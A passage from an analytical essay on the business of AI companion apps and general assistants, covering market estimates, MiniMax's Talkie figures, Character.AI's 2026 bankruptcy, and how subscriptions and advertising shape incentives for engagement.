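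Small developers have since entered the market. BusinessGhana (2025) reports that Appfigures, a firm that estimates app downloads and sales, counted 337 companion apps that were active and earning money in 2025. Of these, 128 came out that year, and 17% had the word "girlfriend" in their names. By July 2025, people had downloaded companion apps 220 million times and spent $221 million on them. Downloads in the first half of 2025 reached 60 million, 88% more than in the first half of 2024.

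Few of these apps make much money, since the top tenth take 89% of the revenue. The category earned $82 million in the first half of 2025. At that split, the 34 largest apps would have averaged about $2.1 million each and the other 303 about $30,000, or $5,000 a month. A newcomer's chances are probably worse, because Appfigures left out apps that had failed and left the stores.

Character.AI ranked second among companion apps on Google Play for downloads in 2024 but 14th for revenue, according to Appfigures' *How Big is Character AI, the Companion App That's Getting Sued*. In the first quarter of 2026, the three companion apps with the most revenue were PolyBuzz, Chai and South Korea's Zeta, according to Sensor Tower figures in DigitalToday.

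For the first time, Andreessen Horowitz's ranking *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (Moore, 2026) excludes products designed mainly for sexual use, so the companion category could appear to be declining because the rules changed. Moore treats these products as a separate category and warns that their absence doesn't mean demand has fallen.

### Four per cent of the money

The published revenue figures measure different things.

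| Period | What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | All companion apps (Appfigures) | $82 million |
| First quarter of 2026 | All companion apps (Sensor Tower) | About 30% more than the previous quarter |
| First half of 2026 | Romantic and sexual companion apps only | $162.8 million |
| First half of 2026 | All AI apps (Sensor Tower) | More than $4 billion |

Companion app revenue probably more than doubled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. The later half-year figure is about double the earlier one, even though it leaves out apps for friendship, fantasy and other role play. If those apps brought in a third of the category's revenue, the total for the first half of 2026 would be about $244 million, nearly three times the figure for a year earlier.

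Sensor Tower's 30% doesn't settle which is right, because it is growth over one quarter rather than a year. Revenue would nearly triple in a year if it grew 30% every quarter, and it would double at about 19% a quarter. Companion app revenue did grow faster that quarter than revenue from assistants or any other kind of generative AI app that Sensor Tower tracks.

Store fees can also make two estimates look further apart than they are. Apple and Google keep up to 30% of what customers pay, and Appfigures publishes figures both before and after fees. Its 2024 article estimated Character.AI's revenue at $3.7 million since launch, after fees, and $400,000 for that September, before fees. If the $162.8 million for 2026 is what developers received, customers may have paid as much as $233 million.

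$162.8 million is about 4% of Sensor Tower's total of more than $4 billion for all AI apps. Adding store fees would raise the share to nearly 6%. If companion apps that aren't romantic earn a third of all companion app revenue, including them would raise it to about 9%.

Sensor Tower's total covers only in-app purchases, so it omits advertising revenue and web subscriptions. Adult companion services may depend heavily on web sales because app stores restrict sexual content, but ChatGPT and Claude also sell many subscriptions on the web. Moore's figures for spending on American consumers' payment cards include web purchases. In them, the top 10% of spenders account for about half of AI spending, and they disproportionately buy tools for coding, productivity and creative work.

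### The claim of 6.7 billion hours

Companion apps could take up a lot of people's time even if they earn little revenue. One claim, which seems too high, is that Americans spent 6.7 billion hours on them in a single quarter. Sensor Tower projected that people worldwide would spend 36 billion hours on all generative AI apps in the first half of 2026, or about 18 billion a quarter. If the claim were true, Americans' time on companion apps would equal 37% of that quarterly total. It would also average 13 minutes a day across the entire US population, while the average ChatGPT user spends about seven minutes a day on ChatGPT.

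DatingNews reports Sensor Tower's own estimate as about 580 million hours in the first quarter of 2025 and 705 million a year later, so the claim is nearly ten times too high. The most likely explanation is a misplaced decimal point, since 670 million hours would fall between those two figures. The claimed figure may instead cover Americans' use of all AI apps, including general assistants, which could well run to billions of hours.

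The corrected figure is still large. Americans spent 705 million hours on companion apps, two and a half times the 280 million they spent on dating and social discovery apps. Those American hours alone are about 4% of the time spent on generative AI apps worldwide, so companion apps' global share of time is higher than 4% and may well exceed their share of revenue.

American use of companion apps grew by 22% over the year, while worldwide use of all generative AI apps doubled. DatingNews also reports that worldwide time spent on companion apps more than doubled in the first half of 2026. That may be a mistake, because Sensor Tower's announcement makes almost the same statement about all generative AI apps. If the DatingNews figure is correct, companion apps have roughly kept their share of people's time worldwide.

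App figures exclude people who use companion services in a browser. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) estimates that companion platforms receive between 1.1 and 2.2 billion visits a month worldwide, 30% of them to romantic and sexual sites (44% in the UK). But a session lasts only 3.5 minutes on average, so the visits would total between 190 and 390 million hours a quarter. That would be less than 2% of the roughly 23 billion hours that Sensor Tower estimates people spent on generative AI websites in the first quarter of 2026.

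Romantic and sexual sites also have fewer returning visitors and shorter sessions than mixed-use companion sites, so they look more important when measured by visits than by hours.

### Talkie's users and revenue

The best figures for a single companion app come from MiniMax, a Chinese AI company that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax runs the companion app Talkie outside China and a Chinese version, Xingye, in China. It also runs Hailuo AI, which makes images and videos. Its prospectus gives figures for these products for the first nine months of 2025, which allow a rare comparison between a companion app and a creative tool from the same company.

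| January to September 2025 | Talkie and Xingye | Hailuo AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly users | 20.1 million | 5.6 million |
| New users | 51.0 million | 36.6 million |
| Users who paid at least once | 1.39 million | 311,000 |
| Average spending per paying user | $5 | $56 |
| Revenue from users | $7.6 million | $17.5 million |
| Revenue from advertising | $11.2 million | – |
| Total revenue | $18.8 million | $17.5 million |

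The companion apps, Talkie and Xingye, had more than three times as many monthly users as Hailuo but made only slightly more money. They brought in about 10 cents a month per monthly user, compared with 34 cents for Hailuo. The number of people who paid for Talkie or Xingye had nearly tripled since the same months of 2024, but their average spending had fallen from $7 to $5.

Advertising supplied 60% of the companion apps' revenue, so an estimate based on app store purchases would have missed most of it. The same could be true of other free companion apps, which is a good reason to treat the 4% above as a low estimate.

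Talkie and Xingye retain users better than Hailuo does. They added about 5.7 million new users a month, equal to 28% of their monthly users. The figure for Hailuo was 72%, so most of its users in a given month may have been new.

MiniMax doesn't publish churn, but its figures allow a rough estimate. Between the first nine months of 2024 and the same months of 2025, average monthly users of Talkie and Xingye rose by 7.7 million, or about 0.6 million a month. With 5.7 million people joining each month, about 5 million must have been leaving, which is a quarter of all monthly users. That matches the estimate of ChatGPT's monthly churn. The true number could be lower, because MiniMax counts devices, so someone with a new phone counts as a new user. It could also be higher, because people who return after a break replace others who leave but aren't counted as new.

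By September 2025, 147 million devices or accounts had used Talkie or Xingye, but only about one in seven was active in an average month. Monthly users rose by 62% in a year, even though the number of new users fell slightly, from 55.1 million to 51.0 million. People were probably staying longer, although the 30.5 million new users who joined in the last quarter of 2024 also contributed to the rise.

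MiniMax now depends much less on companion apps. Talkie and Xingye brought in 64% of its revenue in 2024 and 35% in the first nine months of 2025. In the first half of 2026, all its consumer products together brought in 37%, according to MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Consumer revenue doubled to $42.6 million, but sales to developers and businesses grew eightfold to $73.9 million. MiniMax no longer lists Talkie separately, and it names only Hailuo when explaining the consumer growth.

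MiniMax still develops models for its companion apps, however. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes M2-her, which it released in late 2025 to run Talkie and Xingye. MiniMax tested M2-her on conversations of 100 turns, while it promoted the main models in the same series for coding and office work.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI had about as many monthly users as Talkie and Xingye. In 2025 its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said that 20 million people used it each month and that users spent an average of 80 minutes a day chatting. The Decoder compared this with 95 minutes for TikTok and 70 for Instagram.

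The 80-minute figure probably covers only people who open the app on a given day. If all 20 million monthly users had spent that long every day, the total would have been 2.4 billion hours a quarter. That is more than 25% of Sensor Tower's estimate of the time people worldwide then spent on all generative AI apps. ChatGPT's average covers all its monthly users, so it isn't comparable with Character.AI's figure.

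Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would close the platform if nobody made a suitable offer to keep it running. It was losing $8 million a month, according to *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026). Its advertising revenue had grown fivefold in 13 months, from $0.5 million to $2.5 million a month, but computing made up 45% of its costs.

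Very few Character.AI users paid for it. *Character.AI破产启示录* (杨, 2026) reports about 139,000 subscribers, less than 0.7% of monthly users. That is more than triple Appfigures' 2024 estimate of a little over 40,000, but still far too few to cover costs. Computing alone cost $56.1 million in the first eight months of 2026.

A rough calculation per user shows the problem. Computing cost about 35 cents a month for each of 20 million monthly users. Advertising brought in about 12 cents. If subscribers still paid the 2024 price of $9.99, subscriptions added another 7 cents before store fees. The company was therefore losing about 16 cents per user each month before it paid any staff, lawyers or other bills. (杨 also puts operating costs at $30 million a month, but that can't be right if the monthly loss was $8 million.)

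Heavy use makes this worse because a companion app's computing costs rise with every conversation, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). By contrast, a film or a game costs its maker little more when people spend longer on it. A companion company with few subscribers gains from another hour of chat only if the extra advertising revenue covers the extra computing costs.

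Character.AI doesn't seem to have lost its audience. It stopped offering open-ended chat to under-18s by 25 November 2025, partly in response to questions from regulators (Fortune, 2025). Most of its users were Generation Z or younger, so this was likely to cause a sharp fall in numbers. Yet at the time of the bankruptcy it was reported to have more than 20 million monthly users, who spent an average of 75 minutes a day on it. Adults may have replaced the teenagers who left, some teenagers may have passed as adults, or the reported figure may have been out of date.

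Buyers showed little interest in those users. According to 杨, none of 28 potential buyers wanted the whole company. Disney offered $20 million to license some of the company's intellectual property and hired Anand and about 65 technical staff. Webrazzi's *İflas eden Character.AI, 21 milyon kullanıcının verilerini 10 milyon dolara satabilir* (2026) reports that in early December the company was considering selling the data of 21 million users, including their chat histories, for $10 million (about 48 cents a person), and that the attorneys general of 42 American states objected.

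Companion apps may still be able to survive. Character.AI faced lawsuits over harm to children, and its founders had left for Google in 2024. PolyBuzz and Chai were less famous but had more revenue, though revenue rankings don't show whether either makes a profit. But the bankruptcy is evidence against the idea that an app that people use for over an hour a day will necessarily find a way to make money from their attention.

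### South Korea, Japan and China

Among companion apps, Zeta's revenue grew fastest in early 2026. The South Korean company Scatter Lab launched the app in April 2024, and its users create characters and continue stories with them. DigitalToday reports that three of the ten companion apps whose revenue grew fastest in the first quarter were Korean.

Zeta is also popular abroad. People downloaded it about 400,000 times in March 2026, most often in Japan, followed by the United States and then South Korea. Over a year, the number of people using only the app rose by 81%, and the number using both the app and the website rose by 157%. Some of this growth came from advertising, since Zeta had the largest share of TikTok advertising of any generative AI app that quarter.

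Korean teenagers may use companion apps very heavily. Forrester's *The State Of GenAI And Consumers For 2026* reports that a quarter of them spend an average of two hours and 45 minutes a day on Zeta, which is twice Character.AI's average and about 24 times ChatGPT's. As with Character.AI, the average may include only days on which people open the app. If the figure is roughly right, a companion app can become a major part of teenage life in one country while remaining minor elsewhere, and worldwide averages would hide this.

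The Chinese market is harder to measure because MiniMax combines Xingye's figures with Talkie's. Mainland China supplied 27% of MiniMax's total revenue in 2025. If the same share applied to its companion apps, Xingye would have brought in about $5 million in the first nine months of that year. This is a guess, and it covers only one app in the Chinese market.

### Where people go for company

The size of the companion app market doesn't show how many people want company from AI, because most of them use general assistants for it. Before starting a four-week trial, Kirk and colleagues surveyed the 2,028 British adults taking part. In the previous year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, including 8% who did so weekly and 4% daily. Of the people who had used AI in these ways, 68% used a general assistant such as ChatGPT and 5% used an AI made for companionship.

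As shares of all adults, these are about 22% for general assistants and 1.7% for dedicated apps, a ratio of nearly 14 to one. The 5% is only about 33 people, so the true share could easily be 3% or 7%, but general assistants would still be far ahead. The survey also counted anyone who had sought emotional support once in a year, which shows much less interest than having an AI partner does.

Dedicated apps do better among people with a stronger interest in AI companionship. In the survey of adults who chat with AI for social reasons, about a fifth named a dedicated app as their companion. We would expect this if occasional users make do with the assistant they have and some of the more committed ones look for a dedicated app.

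Kirk and colleagues also found that the odds of having sought companionship or support from AI were 11 times as high among heavy users of AI as among others. Some people may use AI heavily because they are lonely, but many may also start with practical requests and later confide in an assistant they already use every day.

Conversely, many people who use companion apps aren't looking for a companion. DatingNews reports that in Sensor Tower's survey, 12% of 18- to 24-year-olds had used such an app in the previous three months, and only a third of those, or about 4% of the age group, said they wanted genuine companionship. Others may have come for stories, games or sexual content, or out of curiosity. Curious users may not stay long, which would help explain why Sensor Tower found that companion apps keep fewer of their new users than dating apps do.

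### Forecasts

Appfigures predicted in 2025 that companion apps would earn more than $120 million that year. The forecast was cautious, since the apps had already made $82 million by the end of June, and they almost certainly passed it. If the $162.8 million for the first half of 2026 was split evenly between the two quarters, and first-quarter revenue was 30% higher than in the previous quarter, the apps made about $63 million in the last three months of 2025. That calculation combines estimates of different scope, but the result is well above the $38 million they needed in the whole second half to reach the forecast. Revenue for the year was probably at least $160 million, about what the apps would have made if the second half had only matched the first.

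Forrester predicted that 20% of Generation Z and Generation Alpha, roughly everyone born since the late 1990s, would take up AI companions in 2026. With less than a month of the year left, whether the prediction was right depends on what counts as a companion. Sensor Tower's figure of 12% for dedicated apps suggests the forecast was too high, but that survey covered only 18- to 24-year-olds, and teenagers may use these apps more.

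If the forecast includes people who turn to ChatGPT for company, it was probably true before 2026 began. In Kirk and colleagues' survey, a third of British adults of all ages had already sought companionship or support from AI, and younger people were more likely to have. Kirk and colleagues also mention reports that as many as 70% of American teenagers had used AI for companionship. Forrester's own survey found that 12% of online adults in the United States and Britain regarded AI tools as a friend or companion, which is a stricter test than having used one for support. The forecast could be much too high or far too low depending on who it counts, so it is of little use to anyone deciding whether to build a companion app.

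## What subscriptions and advertising reward

Character.AI, which filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, had plenty of its users' attention but too little revenue. What subscribers or advertisers pay for affects whether an assistant company gains more by finishing a user's task or by keeping her talking.

### Four sources of money

A flat monthly subscription brings in the same amount however long the subscriber talks, but longer conversations cost more to run. Return visits and finished tasks bring in no extra money, though they may persuade the subscriber to renew.

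Longer conversations can still bring in money when subscribers reach their usage limits and pay for more. In November 2026, OpenAI corrected a billing error and told subscribers that they would reach their limits on GPT-6.2 Astra, one of its newest models, 40% faster. Heavy users may now have to buy credits or a more expensive plan, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B*.

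Advertisers can pay each time an ad appears, gets a click, or leads to a sale. Payment per appearance rewards long conversations and frequent visits, because every further reply is another place for an ad. Payment per click or sale rewards conversations that lead to a purchase. A shopping commission, which a shop pays when the assistant sends it a customer, works the same way, so a longer chat helps only if it makes the sale more likely.

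Companion apps also sell extra messages and other in-app features. These sales can reward emotional pressure directly, as with the woman who had to buy more messages after winning back her AI boyfriend.

A company has to weigh all this against the cost of producing replies. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* puts OpenAI's computing costs in 2025 at an estimated $9 billion or more. At 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day, $9 billion a year is about one cent per message. An extra message probably cost well under that, because the same computers also trained new models and served business customers.

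### What session length can't show

Even a company that only wants to make its users happy can keep them using its product for too long. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how this happens, using a mathematical model of someone looking at posts or videos. It compares the company to a party host who refills an empty bowl of crisps without knowing whether the guest loved them or was hoping somebody would take the bowl away.

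The model divides the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and counts only what the reflective self wants as the user's real benefit. Each item is worth v on average, while the time it takes would have been worth W elsewhere. After each item there is a probability q that the reflective self still wants more. Once it has had enough, the user can leave only when an item fails to tempt the impulsive self. Each item tempts the impulsive self with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness". On average, this gives:

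items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first part covers the time the user wanted to spend and the second covers any time beyond that. The extra time makes the session longer but reduces the benefit. The figures below are invented and use v = 2 and W = 1.

| Version of the product | q | p | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
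| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More interesting | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| As moreish as the user will accept | 0.80 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

A company that tested the second and third versions would see sessions lengthen from five items to eight in both cases. It couldn't tell from session length that one version had made users better off and the other worse off. If it made the third version still more moreish, sessions would lengthen until the user's net benefit reached zero. Beyond that point she would stop coming, so engagement would be highest just before she left.

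Kleinberg and colleagues don't conclude that all moreishness is bad, since a more tempting item can also be more valuable. If an item's value rises with p, so that v = 2 + 0.8p, the user's benefit rises from 5 to a peak of 6, when p is 0.5 and the session lasts six items. The longest session she will accept has nearly 14 items and leaves her with no benefit. Similarly, a moderately warm assistant could be better company than a cold one, but beyond some point more charm would only keep the user there longer.

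The model fits assistants imperfectly. It assumes that a user eventually quits because she knows how much she gains from an average visit. The students in Bo and colleagues' experiment didn't realise that an agreeable chatbot was making their work worse, and someone in that position might never quit. The model also counts a long session as a good sign if the reflective self wants it, but a long session with an assistant may only mean that the task took too long.

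A subscription gives the company information that session length doesn't. The user decides whether to renew when she isn't in the middle of a conversation, and the fee raises the benefit she needs to justify staying. In the example, a fee equivalent to 2 units per session would make her leave once p passed 0.75 instead of 0.83. The company could still make the product more moreish than she would like, but not by as much. A subscription company that judged its updates by session length would repeat the host's mistake.

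### Two invented assistants

Suppose one assistant solves a typical task in 4 minutes and another keeps the user in conversation for 12. Each user has 30 conversations a month. Computing costs a tenth of a cent per minute. An ad appears every 4 minutes, and the advertiser pays one cent each time.

Under advertising, the quick assistant brings in 30 cents per user a month and the slow one 90 cents. After paying for computing, their makers keep 18 cents and 54 cents. Under a $20 subscription with no ads, they keep $19.88 and $19.64, so the slow assistant's extra minutes cost its maker 24 cents.

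A user's total value also depends on how long she stays. If the same share of users leaves every month, her total value is the monthly profit from her divided by that share. The table keeps the slow assistant's monthly retention at 90% and varies the quick one's.

| Assistant | Users who stay each month | Total profit per user, advertising | Total profit per user, subscription |
|---|---|---|---|
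| Slow | 90% | $5.40 | $196 |
| Quick | 85% | $1.20 | $133 |
| Quick | 90% | $1.80 | $199 |
| Quick | 95% | $3.60 | $398 |
| Quick | 97% | $6.00 | $663 |

Under subscription, the quick assistant overtakes the slow one if it keeps 89.9% of its users each month, so it wins when their retention is equal. Under advertising, it has to keep 96.7%, which means losing users at a third of the slow assistant's rate. It could also catch up if its users brought three times as many tasks.

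Subscriptions reward whatever makes people renew, which can be affection for an assistant as well as the work it finishes, so they don't inherently favour the quick assistant. If 95% of users stayed with the slow one because they had grown fond of it, and 90% stayed with the quick one, the slow one would win under both subscriptions and advertising.

The kind of advertising matters just as much. If the advertiser instead pays 20 cents per click, and one conversation in twenty leads to a click regardless of length, each conversation brings in an average of one cent. After computing costs, the quick assistant makes 0.6 cents per conversation, while the slow one loses 0.2 cents. Advertising on these terms favours the quick assistant even more than subscription does.

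### Advertising comes to ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, according to 杨's *ChatGPT 广告年化收入运行率已达 10 亿美元* (2026). The ads appear for free users and for subscribers to Go, the $8-a-month plan, who together make up the great majority of ChatGPT's weekly users.

ChatGPT's advertising run rate, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year, passed $100 million in less than two months, with more than 600 advertisers (CNBC, cited in Mobile Marketing Reads' *OpenAI ad pilot surpasses $100M run rate within weeks of launch*). OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that the run rate had reached $1 billion by 31 August. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said in early December that it had been $2 billion before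 the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday.

Cyber Monday is one of the best days of the year for advertising, so $2 billion is the safer figure. Actual ad revenue for 2026 will be lower still. If the run rate rose steadily between these announcements and held at $3 billion through December, revenue for the year would total about $0.9 billion. In April, OpenAI had expected $2.5 billion, according to The Daily Upside.

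Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's business. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts the company's total annualized revenue at about $50 billion, so ads supply between 4 and 6% of it. Ad revenue of $2 billion a year, spread across 1.2 billion weekly users, is about $1.67 per user. A subscriber paying $20 a month brings in as much revenue as advertising does from 144 average users.

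Ads may not cover the cost of the conversations they appear in. OpenAI's 2025 computing bill was about $11 for each of the 800 million weekly users it had late that year. Ads at their current level would cover the cost of serving an average user only if serving users made up less than about 15% of that bill. The ad revenue and computing costs come from different years, but the comparison suggests that OpenAI doesn't yet have much to gain from making free users talk for longer.

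OpenAI also has easier ways to sell more ads than making conversations longer. In March, fewer than 20% of free and Go users saw an ad on a given day, according to Doolpa's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Ad Pilot Hits $100M Annualized Revenue in Six Weeks* (2026). OpenAI can still show ads to more people, in more countries and beside more replies. Once it has done that, longer conversations will be one of the few ways left to show more ads.

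### Keeping ads out of the answers

OpenAI says that ads are always labelled and separate from ChatGPT's answers, and that advertising doesn't influence them. Advertisers can't read private conversations, but the ad system uses the current conversation to choose a relevant ad. In some countries, depending on the user's settings, it also draws on their wider use of ChatGPT.

These rules guard against ChatGPT recommending a tent because its maker paid for the recommendation, but they do less to prevent answers that keep the user talking. OpenAI can gain from such answers without any advertiser influencing them, because it can show another ad beneath the next reply. OpenAI also says it will explore "more native" ways for businesses to deal with users in ChatGPT, which could make it harder to keep ads separate from answers.

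OpenAI's limits on showing ads may protect users more than the labels do. Doolpa reports that ads don't appear near health, mental health or political topics, or to anyone under 18. If OpenAI keeps to this, a long conversation about despair costs it money and brings in no ad revenue. OpenAI still has some incentive to encourage such conversations, because someone who confides in ChatGPT at night may come back in the morning to ask about running shoes and see ads.

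### Can advertising reward good advice?

Advertising doesn't have to reward wasted time. OpenAI reports that advertisers in most ChatGPT campaigns now pay per click or bid for outcomes such as a sale, which is closer to the click example above than to payment per appearance. People who buy a bad dishwasher on an assistant's advice will send it back and probably ask somebody else next time. On this view, an assistant that sells things has to be good at finding what people need.

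Some evidence supports this. Sensor Tower found that AI assistants were sending more visitors to shopping sites in every major retail category, and that Amazon customers who used its assistant, Rufus, bought something at nearly twice the rate of those who didn't. But people who ask detailed questions about a product are probably already close to buying it, so Rufus may have caused only part of the difference. Results for ads in ChatGPT are mixed. OpenAI cites an online shop that earned three times what it spent on ads over 28 days, but MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that advertising agencies had been saying they weren't seeing results.

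Even where the ads work, they reward only advice that ends in a purchase. The woman with the houseplant business is an attractive customer for makers of website software, packaging and accounting tools, but mainly if she goes ahead. An assistant that encourages her creates more occasions for an ad than one that tells her to keep her job and test the idea at weekends, in which case she may buy nothing for months. Returns and complaints penalise bad advice about which website software to buy, but not about whether to start the business. Payment by results therefore favours usefulness when people already know what they want to do, but flattery when they are still deciding.

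### Ads now or subscribers later

Showing ads can also reduce a company's subscription revenue, because ads may drive away people who would have subscribed later. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) model this tradeoff in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, where the company decides at each request from a non-subscriber whether to attach an ad to the reply. In the model, a reply costs the same to produce with or without an ad.

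In their model, reading ad-free replies builds up good experience, which makes a user more likely to stay and eventually to subscribe. Reading replies with ads makes her more likely to leave, though it also lowers the amount of good experience she needs before she pays to be rid of them. The company should show an ad whenever this sum is positive:

(chance that she reads the reply × ad revenue) + patience × (her future value after an ad − her future value after an ad-free reply)

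Patience is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the company values future money. Suppose patience is 0.9, an ad lowers a user's future value by two cents, and she is certain to read the reply. The ad then has to earn more than 1.8 cents to be worth showing. An ad shown with an answer about hotels in Lisbon might earn that much, but one shown with a fix to a formula wouldn't.

Zhang and colleagues then simulated 500 users over 20 periods. A company that always showed ads earned money early but lost users and gained few subscribers. One that never showed ads had the most subscribers but the highest early costs. The best policy showed ads in some replies and not others, depending on the user and the request. Switching to ad-free replies late didn't recover the losses the ads had caused. Stronger competition favoured fewer ads, since annoyed users could go elsewhere.

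These results follow largely from the assumptions, especially that ads drive users away and ad-free replies win them over. The simulations don't test whether ChatGPT's users behave this way, and the finding about competition also depends on an assumption about the long-run value of ad-free replies. The main version assumes that subscribers never cancel, so it leaves out the renewals that decided the contest between the two invented assistants. The company can change only the ads, not the replies, and the "good experience" that leads to a subscription could come from either a repaired formula or a compliment.

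In the model, a less patient company shows more ads, which may soon matter in practice. Before going public, OpenAI reportedly wants its staff to focus on short-term revenue instead of adding users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026).

Anthropic keeps Claude free of ads and mocked OpenAI's advertising plans in its Super Bowl commercials. Google has put ads into some of its AI products, but it is under less pressure to earn money from Gemini itself because it makes more than $260 billion a year from advertising. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* argues that Gemini justifies its cost if it stops people from taking their searches to ChatGPT. That gives Google a reason to keep people coming back to Gemini, whether they return because it is useful or because it is pleasant.

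### Who pays, and how much

Cohen and colleagues estimate that over 90% of ChatGPT's users never pay. Its mobile app took in about $9 million a day in December 2025. If each subscriber paid $20 a month, that would be about 14 million people, or under 4% of its 390 million daily users. The true share is higher because many people subscribe on the web and some pay less than $20.

The same data show how much each assistant's app earned from users worldwide. The last row is calculated from the other two.

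| December 2025 | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue per daily user per day | 2.4 cents | 0.18 cents | 7.6 cents |
| Monthly users active on a given day | 43.5% | 17% | 19.5% |
| Revenue per monthly user per month | 32 cents | 1 cent | 45 cents |

Claude earned more than three times as much as ChatGPT per daily user but only about 1.4 times as much per monthly user, because ChatGPT's users came back on more days. Claude's users opened it less than half as often but paid more, which would fit with paying for work they needed done rather than for daily company. Location also mattered, since Claude's users were concentrated in rich countries, while many of Gemini's were in India and other markets where people pay less for apps.

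Claude's revenue then rose quickly. Its mobile revenue per user in the United States rose from less than $0.50 in September 2025 to $2.76 in May 2026, according to Sensor Tower. A surge of new users normally lowers this average because most newcomers don't pay, but Claude's rose while its share of American users grew. By comparison, Talkie and Xingye made about $0.10 a month per user.

Sensor Tower attributes record spending on AI apps to "utility-driven subscriptions", and Claude is the clearest example. But the spending figure covers only purchases made through phones, so it would also rise if people switched from subscribing on the web to subscribing in the app. It also doesn't establish that subscribers wanted franker answers, since someone who pays for Claude because it writes good code gets its opinion of her business plan as part of the same subscription.

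## Why companies combine assistants and companions or keep them apart

An assistant that helps someone with work can also become a companion, at little extra cost to its maker. The main reasons to combine the two are convenience and price, but reputation and the law give companies reason to keep them apart. In March 2026, OpenAI shelved its plan to let ChatGPT hold erotic conversations, largely because the feature put a much bigger business at risk.

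### What a company gains by combining them

Memory is a large part of the appeal. If the woman with the houseplant business has worked on her budget with ChatGPT for a month, it has a record of her savings, her job and her eleven subscribers. When she wants to talk about a bad day, she doesn't have to explain any of that, whereas in a new companion app she would. She also already opens ChatGPT every day, so she doesn't need to form a new habit.

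People can move a companion to another service, though it takes some work. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) studied people in relationships with general assistants, mostly ChatGPT. Some recreated their companion on another company's assistant after unwelcome updates. Participants found such updates more disruptive than what their friends or the public thought of the relationship.

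A firm can also earn more from one combined subscription than from two separate ones. Suppose one customer would pay $15 a month for help with work and $5 for companionship, and another would pay the reverse. If the firm sells the two separately, it does best by charging $15 for each, and earns $30 because each customer buys only one. Selling them together for $20 would earn it $40, because both customers would subscribe. The advantage shrinks if customers talk for hours, because computing costs rise, as they did at Character.AI.

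Adding a personality is easy by comparison. It may take no more than a page of instructions, and even the steering vector in Kirk and colleagues' trial needed only about 16,000 pairs of replies. Sexual content turned out to be much harder to add.

### OpenAI's adult mode

In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would soon write erotica for verified adults. *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (Nolan, 2025) describes signs of demand for such content. xAI had already added a sexualised anime character called Ani to Grok, and the investment firm Ark Invest estimated that adult AI services' share of a market once dominated by OnlyFans had grown from 1.5% to 14.5% in a year. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Nolan that OpenAI might be trying to keep users who wanted such content and attract others from specialists such as Replika.

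OpenAI first planned to release the feature in December, then in early 2026, and shelved it indefinitely in March. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives the reasons, drawing on the Financial Times. Engineers struggled to retrain models that had learned to avoid sexual content, and the new training data led the models to produce scenes of incest and bestiality. Advisers feared that users would form unhealthy attachments, and one warned of a "sexy suicide coach". Some employees couldn't see how erotica served the company's mission. Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside".

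The investors were probably right that the upside was small. Romantic and sexual companion apps earned an estimated $162.8 million in the first half of 2026. If OpenAI had captured all of that revenue, it would have added about $326 million a year, or less than 1% of its annualized revenue of about $50 billion. That estimate omits web sales, which matter a lot for adult content, and people who might have subscribed for the erotica and stayed for other features. But even five times as much revenue would have added only about 3%.

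The possible losses were much larger. OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and that same week it had listed them among the main risks to its business. It was also trying to win business customers. The same feature can be a sensible gamble for a start-up but a bad one for OpenAI, because a small companion company can lose only what it owns, which may not be much, while OpenAI would have risked the reputation of all its products.

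Age checks made it harder to combine assistants and companions in one app. OpenAI estimates age from how people use ChatGPT, and in internal tests it misclassified about 10% of users. If that rate applied equally to adults and minors, and a tenth of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users at the time were under 18, OpenAI would have treated 9 million minors as adults and 81 million adults as minors. It can misclassify fewer minors by treating doubtful cases as minors, which is its stated policy, but then more adults have to prove their age. A separate adult app can require proof of age from every customer without requiring it from people who only want help with a spreadsheet.

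In the same week, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its video app, which used a lot of computing power and brought in little revenue. Disney then dropped a planned $1 billion investment in OpenAI. The Next Web reports that investors wanted a "super app" that combined ChatGPT with coding tools. So investors favored combining products when that let ChatGPT take on more work, but saw little to gain from making it more intimate.

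OpenAI says it will study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding what to do, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). In September 2026, the adult content option still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

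### Personalities inside one app

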